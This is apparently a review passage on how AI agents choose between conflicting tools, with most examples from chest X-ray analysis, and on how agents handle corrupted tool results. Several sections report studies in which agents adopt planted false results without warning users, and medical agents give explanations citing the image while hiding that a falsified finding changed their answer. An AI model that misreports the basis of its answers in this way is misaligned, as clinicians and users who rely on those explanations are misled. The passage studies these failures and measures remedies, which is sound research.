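Once every candidate has run, the simplest way to use the results is to take the most common answer. This majority vote needs no training, but the main tables do not include it as a baseline for ToolSelect.

A vote counts weak models' answers as much as strong models', and it fails when the models use different sets of labels, as *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (2026) points out. The second weakness is a reason to leave out a vote for disease detection, but not for VQA, where all 13 models choose from the same options.

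It is hard to guess whether a vote would have come close to ToolSelect's 72.01%. In the experiments by Shihab and colleagues, voting did worse than the best single model on all four tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, voting scored 54.0% and the best single model scored 60.7%. Their pool had some very weak models, but so does the VQA pool, where two of the 13 scored 25% or less.

Weighting the votes can help, though it may only trade one type of error for another. *HalluCXR* (2026) combined six general and medical models on chest X-rays. A rule that required at least three of them to report a finding missed 53.0% of real findings. Giving more weight to models whose confidence better matched their accuracy reduced this to 35.8% but produced more invented findings. Saha and colleagues released the predictions of all 55 models, so other researchers can test voting on ToolSelectBench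 without rerunning the models. Agents can also learn which tool to trust after the tools' results conflict, as in TEA-CXA, which the next section covers.

### What a gap to the oracle can show

For VQA, the best single model scored 63.22% and the oracle 96.49%. Saha and colleagues take this gap as a sign of strong specialisation, meaning that different models are good at different questions, but an oracle over many models would score highly even if every model guessed at random.

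The VQA questions come from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and have four options each. A model that guesses at random is wrong 75% of the time, so the chance that 13 such models, guessing independently, are all wrong is $0.75^{13}$, or about 2.4%. The oracle for these 13 models would therefore score about 97.6%, slightly more than the oracle for the real models.

On yes-or-no questions, an oracle is right every time if one model always answers yes and another always answers no. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) has an example with five simple classifiers on a two-class problem. The best was right 53.5% of the time and the others about 50%, but their oracle scored 99.5%. The pool of disease detectors has models that lean heavily towards each answer, such as D-RSNA and R-All, so its oracle would score high even without any finer specialisation.

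If the 13 VQA models kept their actual accuracies but made independent errors, the oracle would score 99.99%. Its real score is lower because the models often fail on the same questions. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) reports some of its oracles beside a baseline of this kind for comparison.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so some of an oracle's successes may not be repeatable. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. Any selector would be right 10% of the time, but the oracle would score 65.1%, the chance that at least one of the ten models is right.

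Part of an oracle's advantage therefore comes from having several attempts. Chen's *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measured this with three models on 500 mathematics problems, with 30 answers per model for each problem. The best model was right 96.13% of the time. Taking one answer from each of the three models gave at least one correct answer about 98% of the time, and so did taking three answers from the best model alone.

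Luck of this kind does not explain every gap. Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each model and used the majority result to decide whether the model could answer it. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of its lead over the best router remained.

That test removes only the luck that varies from one answer to the next. A VQA model that picks option B whenever it is unsure would still pass every time B was correct. Changing the order of the options would expose this bias. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, two thirds of the programs that a search had judged valid for ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, failed when the options were reordered. The same check on ToolSelectBench would give a better estimate of how much of the VQA oracle's 96.49% a selector could reach.

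A selector's gain on new cases is much better evidence than the oracle gap, and on new VQA cases ToolSelect scores about 9 points higher than the best single model in its pool. Adding one stronger model to the pool might achieve as much. Pal and colleagues tested MedGemma, a Google medical model that is not in the pool, on 41,007 questions from the same source as the VQA queries, and it answered 83.24% correctly. The samples differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but MedGemma's lead over ToolSelect is larger than ToolSelect's lead over the best model in the pool.

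## When chest X-ray tools contradict each other: TEA-CXA

An agent can call several tools itself, read their answers and decide which to believe when they conflict, instead of relying on a selector such as ToolSelect. The agent usually has little basis for this decision, because a tool's description covers what the tool does but not how often it is right. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, February 2026) introduces TEA-CXA, a tool-expertise-aware chest X-ray agent trained to learn from experience how often each tool is right.

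TEA-CXA runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that reads images and text. Its two tools, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, answer questions about medical images. The researchers used only two tools because training time rises markedly with each added tool.

### One training episode

An episode starts with an X-ray and a multiple-choice question whose answer the researchers know. TEA-CXA sends them to its two tools, Lingshu and MedGemma, in parallel. Suppose Lingshu answers "consolidation" and gives a paragraph of reasons, while MedGemma answers "effusion" in one line. The system prompt tells the model to treat such a conflict as an experiment and trust one of the tools at random. Without this instruction, the model might always follow the tool that gives the longer explanation.

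The model then accepts one answer and rejects the other. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.1 for formatting its tool calls correctly and 0.1 for marking its final answer properly. A well-formatted attempt therefore earns 1.2 if right and 0.2 if wrong.

The model makes several attempts at each question. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with those of the whole group:

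$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the right answer is effusion, and three of four attempts follow Lingshu while one follows MedGemma. The mean reward is 0.45. The successful attempt has an advantage $A$ of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempt, including its decision to accept MedGemma's answer, and less likely to write what it wrote in the other three. The update excludes the words that came from the tools. TEA-CXA's weights change so that it tends to follow one tool or the other for a given kind of image and question, but it never stores a table of which tool is good at what.

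If all four attempts had followed Lingshu, each would have earned 0.2, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The instruction to experiment therefore matters for learning as well as for fairness between the tools.

### How much TEA-CXA gained

Huai and colleagues used 618 questions from CheXbench, a chest X-ray benchmark, which takes them from the Rad-Restruct, SLAKE and OpenI collections. They used three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the questions, testing on the rest, and rotating the thirds until they had tested on every question.

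TEA-CXA answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu, 66.7% for MedGemma and 52.4% for Qwen2.5-VL without tools. The paper has no separate ablation table, but several baselines each leave out one part of the method. Qwen2.5-VL with both tools but no training scored 69.3%, slightly worse than Lingshu alone. With reinforcement learning but no tools, it scored 62.8%. Combining that trained model's answers with the tools' answers gave 69.7%. The method of Fallahpour and colleagues, run with the same model and tools, scored 69.6%.

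Huai and colleagues also looked only at questions where the tools conflicted and at least one was right. TEA-CXA chose the right tool in 63.8% of them, and the best rival, the method of Fallahpour and colleagues, in 57.5%. They did not report how often a simple rule of always believing Lingshu would have worked. However, their percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions, and those numbers give the answer:

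| Source of questions | Conflicts with one tool right | Lingshu right | MedGemma right | TEA-CXA chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-Restruct | 26 | 16 | 10 | 18 |
| SLAKE | 29 | 23 | 6 | 26 |
| OpenI | 119 | 59 | 60 | 67 |
| All | 174 | 98 | 76 | 111 |

Always trusting Lingshu would have been right in 56.3% of the 174 conflicts, compared with 54.0% for the untrained agent. TEA-CXA got only 13 more questions right than this simple rule, and because the results have no error bars, that advantage could be partly luck. Most of the conflicts came from OpenI, where the two tools were equally good and TEA-CXA was right 56.3% of the time, not far from a coin toss.

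Overall, TEA-CXA answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu. Better choices between the tools account for 13 of these, so at least 9 must have come from questions that both tools got wrong, where the model must have found or guessed the answer itself. This is plausible, since training without any tools had raised its score by about 10 points. An oracle choosing between the two tools would have scored 82.5%, and TEA-CXA's choices closed only about 17% of the gap between Lingshu and that oracle.

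### Voting and shared errors

Two tools that disagree cannot produce a majority, but three can. Suppose three tools each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. If the three tools always err on the same X-rays, the majority errs on them too, and accuracy stays at 80%. Real tools usually fall between these two cases. If all three are wrong on the same 10% of X-rays and their other errors are independent, the majority is right 86.9% of the time.

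Voting can even be less accurate than using a single tool. Suppose three tools only err in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong on a different 10% of X-rays. Each tool is then wrong on 20% of X-rays, but the majority is wrong on 30%.

A chest CT agent with a majority rule shows how easily tools can make the same errors. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model ten tools and a prompt to double-check findings with several of them and keep the findings that most of them support. The agent starts from a draft report by CT-Chat, a model that reads whole CT scans, and then works through a checklist. After reinforcement learning, its reports scored 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's on macro-averaged F1 (the plain average of F1 scores over 18 diseases). That gain comes from the whole system, including the training, the checklist and the other tools,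 so it does not show how much the majority rule helped.

The trained agent mostly checked the draft by asking more questions of CT-Chat, the model that had written it. CT-Chat may correct itself when asked a narrower question, but two answers from one model are much weaker evidence than answers from two unrelated models. In one published run, the draft mentioned small lung nodules. A separate disease classifier put the probability of nodules at 43% and labelled them absent, but the final report still included them.

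### When one tool should outweigh two

A vote can take account of reliability by giving better tools more weight. If errors are independent, and a tool is right with probability $p$ whether the true answer is yes or no, the best weight is:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose tool A is right 95% of the time and tools B and C are each right 70% of the time. A's weight is 2.94, and B and C have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. If A reports an effusion and both others report none, the weighted vote is for an effusion. If effusion and no effusion were equally likely beforehand, A has about a 78% chance of being right. A simple majority of the three tools would be right 88.9% of the time, less often than A alone.

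The weights should also depend on the type of question. If A is right only 60% of the time about fractures, its weight for fracture questions falls to 0.41, and B and C together outweigh it. TEA-CXA is designed to learn such distinctions without calculating weights.

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained a similar agent with six chest X-ray tools and rewarded it directly for correctly overruling a majority. The agent gains 0.1 if it is right when most of the tools it called are wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when most of them are right. The main reward is $1-(\hat{p}-y)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the agent's estimated probability of a disease and $y$ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. A confident mistake therefore receives a lower reward than a hesitant one.

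Averaged over six sets of X-rays, the agent's accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for a majority vote and 74.7% for the best single tool. Removing the reward for overruling the majority lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on the three sets used for ablations. On those same three sets, accuracy rose from 70.3% when the agent could call one tool to 77.6% with three, but only to 77.8% with six.

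The vote's result depended heavily on how ties were counted. Six tools can split three against three. Counting a tie as "disease absent" gave the 77.6%, and counting it as "disease present" lowered that to 70.9%.

### Settling conflicts without training

*CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicts between tools by looking at the image again. The agent's main model lists the visible evidence for and against each conclusion from a tool, then grades its confidence as high, medium or low. For example, a heart of normal width is evidence against a tool's report of an enlarged heart. When confidence is low, the agent calls another tool that does the same job but has a different design. If the matter is still unclear, it gives a cautious answer that mentions the discrepancy.

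On a broader set of CheXbench tasks than TEA-CXA used, adding this check to the tools raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.4% with Qwen-VL-Max as the main model and from 60.5% to 64.3% with GPT-4o. When Qwen-VL-Max had to identify the angle from which an X-ray was taken, the tools lowered its accuracy from 86.6% to 83.6%, and adding the check restored it to 86.6%.

The same model reads the tools' results and judges them, so the check can be no better than the model's own ability to read images. Lou and colleagues tested the check on four-option questions, presenting each option as the output of a different tool, so three of the four outputs were false. The check raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points. But in three of them the model had scored higher without tools, and in the fourth it had scored almost the same (31.7% without tools, 31.8% with the check). With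 GPT-4o on one collection, the check raised accuracy from 42.0% to 46.2%, but GPT-4o alone had scored 49.7%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that agents that follow a false finding almost never record the conflict, so a written list of evidence may not reveal the problem either.

*RadAgents* (2026), a different system from the CT agent RadAgent, uses outside evidence when its tools conflict. It retrieves the three most similar X-rays and their reports from a large collection, and a model called the synthesizer uses them to decide. In one example, a measuring tool placed the windpipe in the middle of the chest, while a question-answering model answered that it was shifted to the right. Two of the three retrieved cases showed a shift to the right, and the synthesizer correctly chose the question-answering model's answer. Other patients'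 X-rays show the model what a shifted windpipe looks like, though they are not direct evidence about this patient's windpipe.

Retrieval raised RadAgents' accuracy from 71.5% to 74.6% on the 618 questions that TEA-CXA answered, and from 66.9% to 73.6% on the 2,500 questions that Fallahpour and colleagues used. The 74.6% is slightly above TEA-CXA's score, but RadAgents runs on a newer language model and has more tools, so we can't tell from these scores which rule is better.

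Retrieving five cases instead of three raised the share that helped the answer from 62% to 65%, but it also raised the share that harmed it from 14% to 20%. The size of the synthesizer mattered much more. Of 38 conflicts, a model with 4 billion parameters resolved 10, one with 8 billion resolved 17 and one with 30 billion resolved 23.

*DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system mainly for everyday images, gives the tools priority. Three vision-language models answer a question separately, and if they disagree, another model decides which tools could settle the point. In one example, the models disagreed about which days a parking meter was free, and a text-reading tool found "M-F 9am-6pm" on it. The prompt then tells the models to take the tools' information as factual "unless you truly notice something wrong". After a discussion, a final model picks the best answer.

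On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about images, DART scored 68.9%. It scored 65.7% without the tools' outputs and 67.9% with a majority vote in place of the final model. Trusting the tools makes sense for reading a parking meter, which a good text reader rarely gets wrong, but it is riskier in medicine. On a set of questions about 3D medical scans, with MedGemma added as a tool, DART scored 57.8% overall, while the best of its three models scored 56.4% alone. But on questions about abnormalities, DART scored 55.9%, while that same model scored 60.0% and a debate among the three models without tools scored 61.2%. One possible reason is that DART deferred to a weak tool, though Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test this.

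DART and RadAgents seek more evidence only after a disagreement, so they are likely to miss an error that appears in every answer. In TEA-CXA's test, neither tool was right on 108 of the 618 questions, so a rule that can only choose between the two tools' answers must fail on all 108.

An agent can also decline to answer. *MedHarness* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that compares a quick check of an answer with a deeper one. If they disagree, the system can stop, look for more evidence, repair the answer or reject the case. On 512 cases, it released answers for 86.1% and was right in 83.2% of those. A baseline that always ran the full check and released every answer was right in 72.9%. The system withheld answers in about 71 cases, which somebody still has to deal with. Compared with the baseline, it released about 65 fewer wrong answers and about 6 fewer correct ones.

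### When the tools or the patients change

An agent needs cases with known answers to learn which tools to trust, because the reward depends on those answers. The tools must also keep behaving as they did in training. TEA-CXA's training and test questions came from the same three collections, so its test could not show how the agent would perform on a different patient population.

Gan and colleagues did test this. They trained their agent on two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested it on four others as well. One of their baselines used a fixed rule that picked the best tool for each disease. The table compares CheXpert with RSNA, a collection for detecting pneumonia that was new to the agent:

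| Method | CheXpert accuracy | CheXpert F1 | RSNA accuracy | RSNA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent alone | 78.6% | 49.8% | 49.2% | 45.1% |
| Best tool for each disease | 80.1% | 51.6% | 49.2% | 45.1% |
| Majority vote | 76.6% | 49.0% | 74.5% | 60.2% |
| Trained agent | 85.9% | 56.3% | 77.2% | 63.0% |

The fixed rule beat the majority vote on CheXpert but did far worse on RSNA. Its RSNA scores are identical to CheXagent's, so it had evidently learned to rely on CheXagent for pneumonia. The majority vote did better on RSNA because the other five tools could outvote CheXagent when it was wrong.

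The trained agent also stayed accurate on new patients, which shows that its learned trust in tools can carry over to them. But when Gan and colleagues allowed it only one tool call, it seems to have learned to call CheXagent every time. Its accuracy on another new collection, ChestX-ray14, was then 50.7%, the same as CheXagent's. With three tools, it was 69.0%.

Outdated weights can make a vote less accurate than using no weights. If tool A's accuracy falls from 95% to 65% and its weight stays the same, the weighted vote still gives A's answer every time, so it is right 65% of the time. A simple majority of A, B and C would be right 76.3% of the time.

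An update to a tool can have the same effect. If a new version of MedGemma became better than Lingshu at questions about the heart, TEA-CXA would keep following Lingshu's answers, because its weights would not have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their CT agent may become less suited to its tools as the tools change, and suggest repeating the reinforcement learning after a substantial change. Updating ToolSelect's reference cases would in principle take fewer resources than repeating the training. CXRAgent and DART have no learned weights to go out of date, but they also don't record which tools have been reliable.

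Detecting a change in a tool's reliability takes many labelled cases. If a tool is right 80% of the time, an estimate from 100 cases has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it can't reliably distinguish 80% from 85%. For a disease present in 5% of X-rays, a hospital would need about 2,000 labelled X-rays to collect 100 positive cases. It would also have to run each new version of the tool on them.

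## When a tool returns a wrong but plausible result

An agent that calls only one tool has no second result to compare with the first, so if the tool gives a wrong result without reporting an error, the agent must notice the mistake from its own knowledge or by checking further. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models a broken calculator, and accuracy fell as much as 47% below the models' best results without the tool. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step.

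*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, with 14 models and three tools: web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents) and a code executor (which runs programs the agent writes).

### Corrupting three tools

Yang and colleagues tested web search with 418 factual questions. The agent wrote its own queries, and another model edited the real search results to support a wrong answer. For example, when asked to name Germany's chancellor, the agent would read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Of two cruder versions, one inserted "11", the right answer to a different question, and the other inserted an invented name, Teslan Fengrave.

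The sub-agent returned five-sentence summaries of papers and novels, each with one main claim replaced by a false one. For each of 300 arithmetic problems, the code executor ran the agent's program correctly, then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. It also reversed the sign for half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer follows the wrong result, counting only cases in which the agent received that result. A high rate does not by itself show poor judgement, because agents often call tools for things they don't know. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, the adoption rate on questions the same model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

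### How often agents followed the wrong result

The table gives averages over the 14 models for the plausible errors:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The rate at which models adopted wrong answers varied most with the code executor, from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano's rate was this high even though it solved 93.6% of the problems on its own. With web search, even the most resistant model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, adopted 41.1% of the wrong answers.

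Part of the effect with code may come from the prompt, which told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers in the user's message instead, their mean adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%.

Agents caught errors more often when they could easily estimate the right answer. They adopted 14.7% of wrong code results when the sign was reversed and 56.3% when the sign was correct. Among wrong results with the correct sign, they adopted 20.5% for addition and 64.4% for multiplication. But agents also missed some glaring errors, adopting 12.6% of unrelated search answers, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor.

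Stronger models also accepted wrong results. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. *When Tools Lie* (2026) reports a smaller effect on mathematical problems, where a Sonnet model was right in all 31 trials with correct tool results and in 22 of 27 with corrupted ones.

Yang and colleagues also gave six models 54 tasks that needed two tools. The agent had to find a literary fact, look up a number for it in a table and use that number in a calculation. Accuracy was 98.4% when search and the code executor both worked, and 19.8% when both were corrupted. When the sub-agent replaced search, corrupting both tools lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 26.2%.

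These drops are about as large as two separate sources of error would produce. Agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts from search and 52.7% of the wrong calculations. If these errors were independent, an agent would avoid both about 18% of the time (0.374 × 0.473), which is close to the actual accuracy.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning that the result seemed odd. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without that model the share was 1.5%.

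Yang and colleagues had full reasoning traces for two Qwen models and examined those from code problems where the models adopted the tool's wrong number. The traces mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of cases for one model and 96.0% for the other, although this count includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The traces contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of cases, which is stronger evidence that the models often noticed a problem but still gave the tool's answer.

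*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* looked for the same kind of disclosure in the explanations that agents submit with their answers. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a finding that stated the opposite of the truth, either from an analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The audit counted only the questions that each model had first answered correctly, 13 to 18 per model.

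| Model | Changed to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Changed after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The tool column makes Sonnet 5 look better than it should, because the model called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases and so never saw the false finding in the other 7. The two columns also differ in more than the supposed source of the finding. The agent had to request the tool's finding, whereas the radiologist's was already in the conversation. The audit therefore can't show that the models trusted the radiologist's authority.

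The audit sorted the changed answers into 11 groups by model and test condition. In ten groups, none of the explanations mentioned a conflict with the finding, and in the other group 2 of 13 did. Depending on the group, 66.7% to 100% of the explanations cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. Opus 5, for example, first described a diaphragm with a normal dome shape, but after reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it reported that the normal dome was gone. A doctor who read only the second explanation would take it for an independent reading of the image.

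This is a small pilot that ran fewer than the 251 cases planned. All the models came from one company, and a language model labelled the explanations without a human check. The percentages could be quite inaccurate, but it is hard to explain by chance why almost no conflicts were recorded.

### What the remedies cost when the tool is right

Yang and colleagues tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. The first told the agent to compare the tool's result with its own knowledge, the second to run a different check if the two conflicted, and the third to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table gives averages for six models, with accuracy measured on correct tool results and adoption on wrong ones.

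| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

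The instruction to compare reduced adoption of the planted answers most for search and the sub-agent, but it also lowered accuracy with those tools when their results were right. For search, the loss came almost entirely from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. With the instruction, that model also came across the planted answers much less often, so it had probably started answering from memory instead of searching.

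On average, the instruction to compare is a poor trade-off for search. Among questions where the agent saw the wrong answer both with and without the instruction, it cut adoption of that answer by 5.3 percentage points. When the search results were right, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Even if the agent had replaced every wrong answer it avoided this way with a correct one, more than 38% of search results would have to be wrong before the instruction improved overall accuracy.

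Verifying barely reduced accuracy, which makes it the better default, though its effect varied. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong code results from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not improve the same model's use of search. It may also work better in practice than it did here, because the corrupted tools kept returning the same error. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) found that retrying helps agents when an error occurs only once. When the error repeated, agents still adopted it after checking.

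A tool's provider can also attach a reliability label to each result. When models were told to consider the labels, "low" reduced their adoption of wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.3%, while "high" left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. Naming a source, such as Wikipedia or X, made even less difference. Yang and colleagues labeled only wrong results, so it is unknown how often a "low" label would lead a model to reject a correct one.

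Further training did little, and some of it did harm. Supervised fine-tuning on 258 successful runs, including 64 in which the model was given a wrong search result and did not adopt it, raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%. It also cut the model's accuracy with correct results from 94.5% to 85.6%. This may be partly because all the example runs came from Qwen3-30B.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, did somewhat better. With 327 pairs of responses, it lowered adoption by 1.1 to 4.7 points in all three models tested and reduced accuracy by at most 1.7 points. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind TEA-CXA, barely changed accuracy when the tool's results were correct, but it raised adoption in two of the three models. TEA-CXA could learn that one tool was better at certain questions, whereas here a single search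 tool was right in some examples and wrong in others, which gave the model less of a pattern to learn. The training sets were also small, so these results don't rule out success with more data.

The last remedy, activation steering, changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. Yang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier on those numbers, recorded just after a code result arrived. The classifier distinguished wrong results from right ones almost perfectly, even among results the model went on to accept, so the numbers contained information about the errors that the model did not act on.

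They then took the average difference between the model's internal state after wrong results and after right ones, and added some of that difference during generation. Adding a small amount reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted wrong results from 58% to 45% on 100 problems, and left its accuracy with correct results at 100%. However, its accuracy with wrong results rose only from 23% to 29%, because after rejecting a wrong number the model still had to find the right one. Adding the largest amount cut adoption to 3% but also cut accuracy with correct results to 10%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest amount lowered adoption partly because the share of runs without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41%.

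### Tools that make their own mistakes

Specialist tools also make mistakes that no experimenter planted. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models a specialist that assigns research papers to subjects partly by their citation links. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the specialist's answer 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. The specialist could also return a score that flagged papers it was likely to get wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent made a single call without checking the score.

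Deferring was still better than ignoring the tool. On papers that mostly shared a subject with their neighbours in the citation network, the agent was right 71% of the time with the specialist and 42% with no tool. Looking up the neighbours' subjects would have been right 81% of the time. Wang and Vemuri tried a rule that switched to this lookup when the neighbours mostly agreed. It raised accuracy on those papers to 83% but lowered it on the others, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

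Tools can also make answers worse when nobody has tampered with them. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested seven set-ups on 72 real cases, scoring each answer against criteria based on the oncologists' actual decisions. Some weaker models did worse with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored lower in some set-ups when it could search the web and PubMed, a database of medical papers.

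De Almeida and colleagues suggest that searching makes the task harder because the model must decide what to look for, which sources to trust and how they apply to the patient. They did not test this explanation. An oncologist reviewed ten answers from one of the best set-ups and counted 75 errors. In 12 of these, the cited source existed but did not support the claim, and 4 were outdated claims.

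### When an agent should believe its tool

A developer could reduce the adoption rate to zero by making the agent ignore its tools, but the agent would then lose the tools' information. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on questions about long texts that only the sub-agent could read. The models answered 40.3% of the questions correctly by themselves and 99.2% with an accurate report. They also adopted 94.7% of the false reports, which is unsurprising because they had little other information.

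Suppose an agent answers a type of yes-or-no question correctly with probability $a$, its tool does so with probability $t$, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the tool is right is:

$$P = \frac{t(1-a)}{t(1-a) + a(1-t)}$$

If the agent is right 75% of the time and the tool 95%, the tool is right in about 86% of disagreements. With no other information, the agent should follow the tool every time. It would then be right 95% of the time, but it would also adopt every wrong result, giving it an adoption rate of 100%. If the tool's accuracy dropped to 60%, the tool would be right in only a third of disagreements, and the agent should keep its own answer. An adoption rate is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's accuracy when the tool is right.

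The value of rejecting a result also depends on what the agent can do instead. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared right, wrong and missing search results on questions that require facts from several pages. Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored 44.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when the search results were right, 22.3 when there were none and 4.7 when they were wrong. Ignoring the search tool would gain 17.6 points when the results were wrong and lose 22.5 when they were right, so it would raise the average score only if more than about 56% of searches returned wrong results like these.

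Some models already trust their tools too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that write and run code to solve mathematical problems. In every combination of model and test, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct tool result. Telling the model to accept a result when it had been confident in the code, and to think again when it had not, raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. This method would not catch a faulty code executor, because it considers only the model's confidence in the code it wrote.

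Opus 5 may have made the same mistake in the medical audit. It resisted nearly all the tool's false findings, but in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the finding was true or false. It had been wrong in 5 of the 18 cases without the tool, so it probably ignored some true findings that would have corrected it.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, define good reliance as the choice with the lowest expected cost, including the costs of checking and of errors. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of them. Other models often checked when the expected benefit was smaller than the cost. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Gemini 3.8 Flash tested in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. One of these tests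 cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

The scenarios specified how the partner behaved and the consequences of each mistake, information that rarely comes with real tools. Even without its tool's error rate, an agent can still tell the user when a result conflicts with its own knowledge. In tests by Yang and colleagues, when the tool results were correct, instructing agents to do this lowered average accuracy by less than two points for search and the sub-agent, and did not lower it for the code executor.

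## Faults in the middle of a chain of tool calls

Many tasks need several calls, with each call using the result of the one before. If the agent accepts a wrong result early on, every later call may build on it. Suppose a task needs five dependent calls and each is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs them, the chance that all five are right is:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

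About 23% of tasks would therefore contain an error. With 20 calls, that share rises to 64%.

The same formula gives the number of steps, $H$, that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate, $s$. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write it as $H = \ln(s)/\ln(p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy per step. An agent with 95% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without an error. At 99%, the number rises to 69, so a gain of four percentage points allows a chain about five times as long.

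### Correlated errors, checks and retries

Errors are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that in half of the tasks every call is right, and in the other half each call is right 90% of the time. Average accuracy per call is still 95%, but all five calls are right in about 80% of tasks, compared with 77% if errors were independent. If the five calls in a task were always right or wrong together, the figure would be 95%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues instead that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than the simple formula predicts. With two calls, though, a positive correlation always raises the chance that both are right, as long as accuracy per call stays the same.

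Differences between tasks also make it hard to measure compounding from success rates. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. In 2026, he concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing different tasks cannot establish such a decline, because the runs that survive longest tend to be on easier tasks.

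An early error can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and planted wrong totals in the conversation. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

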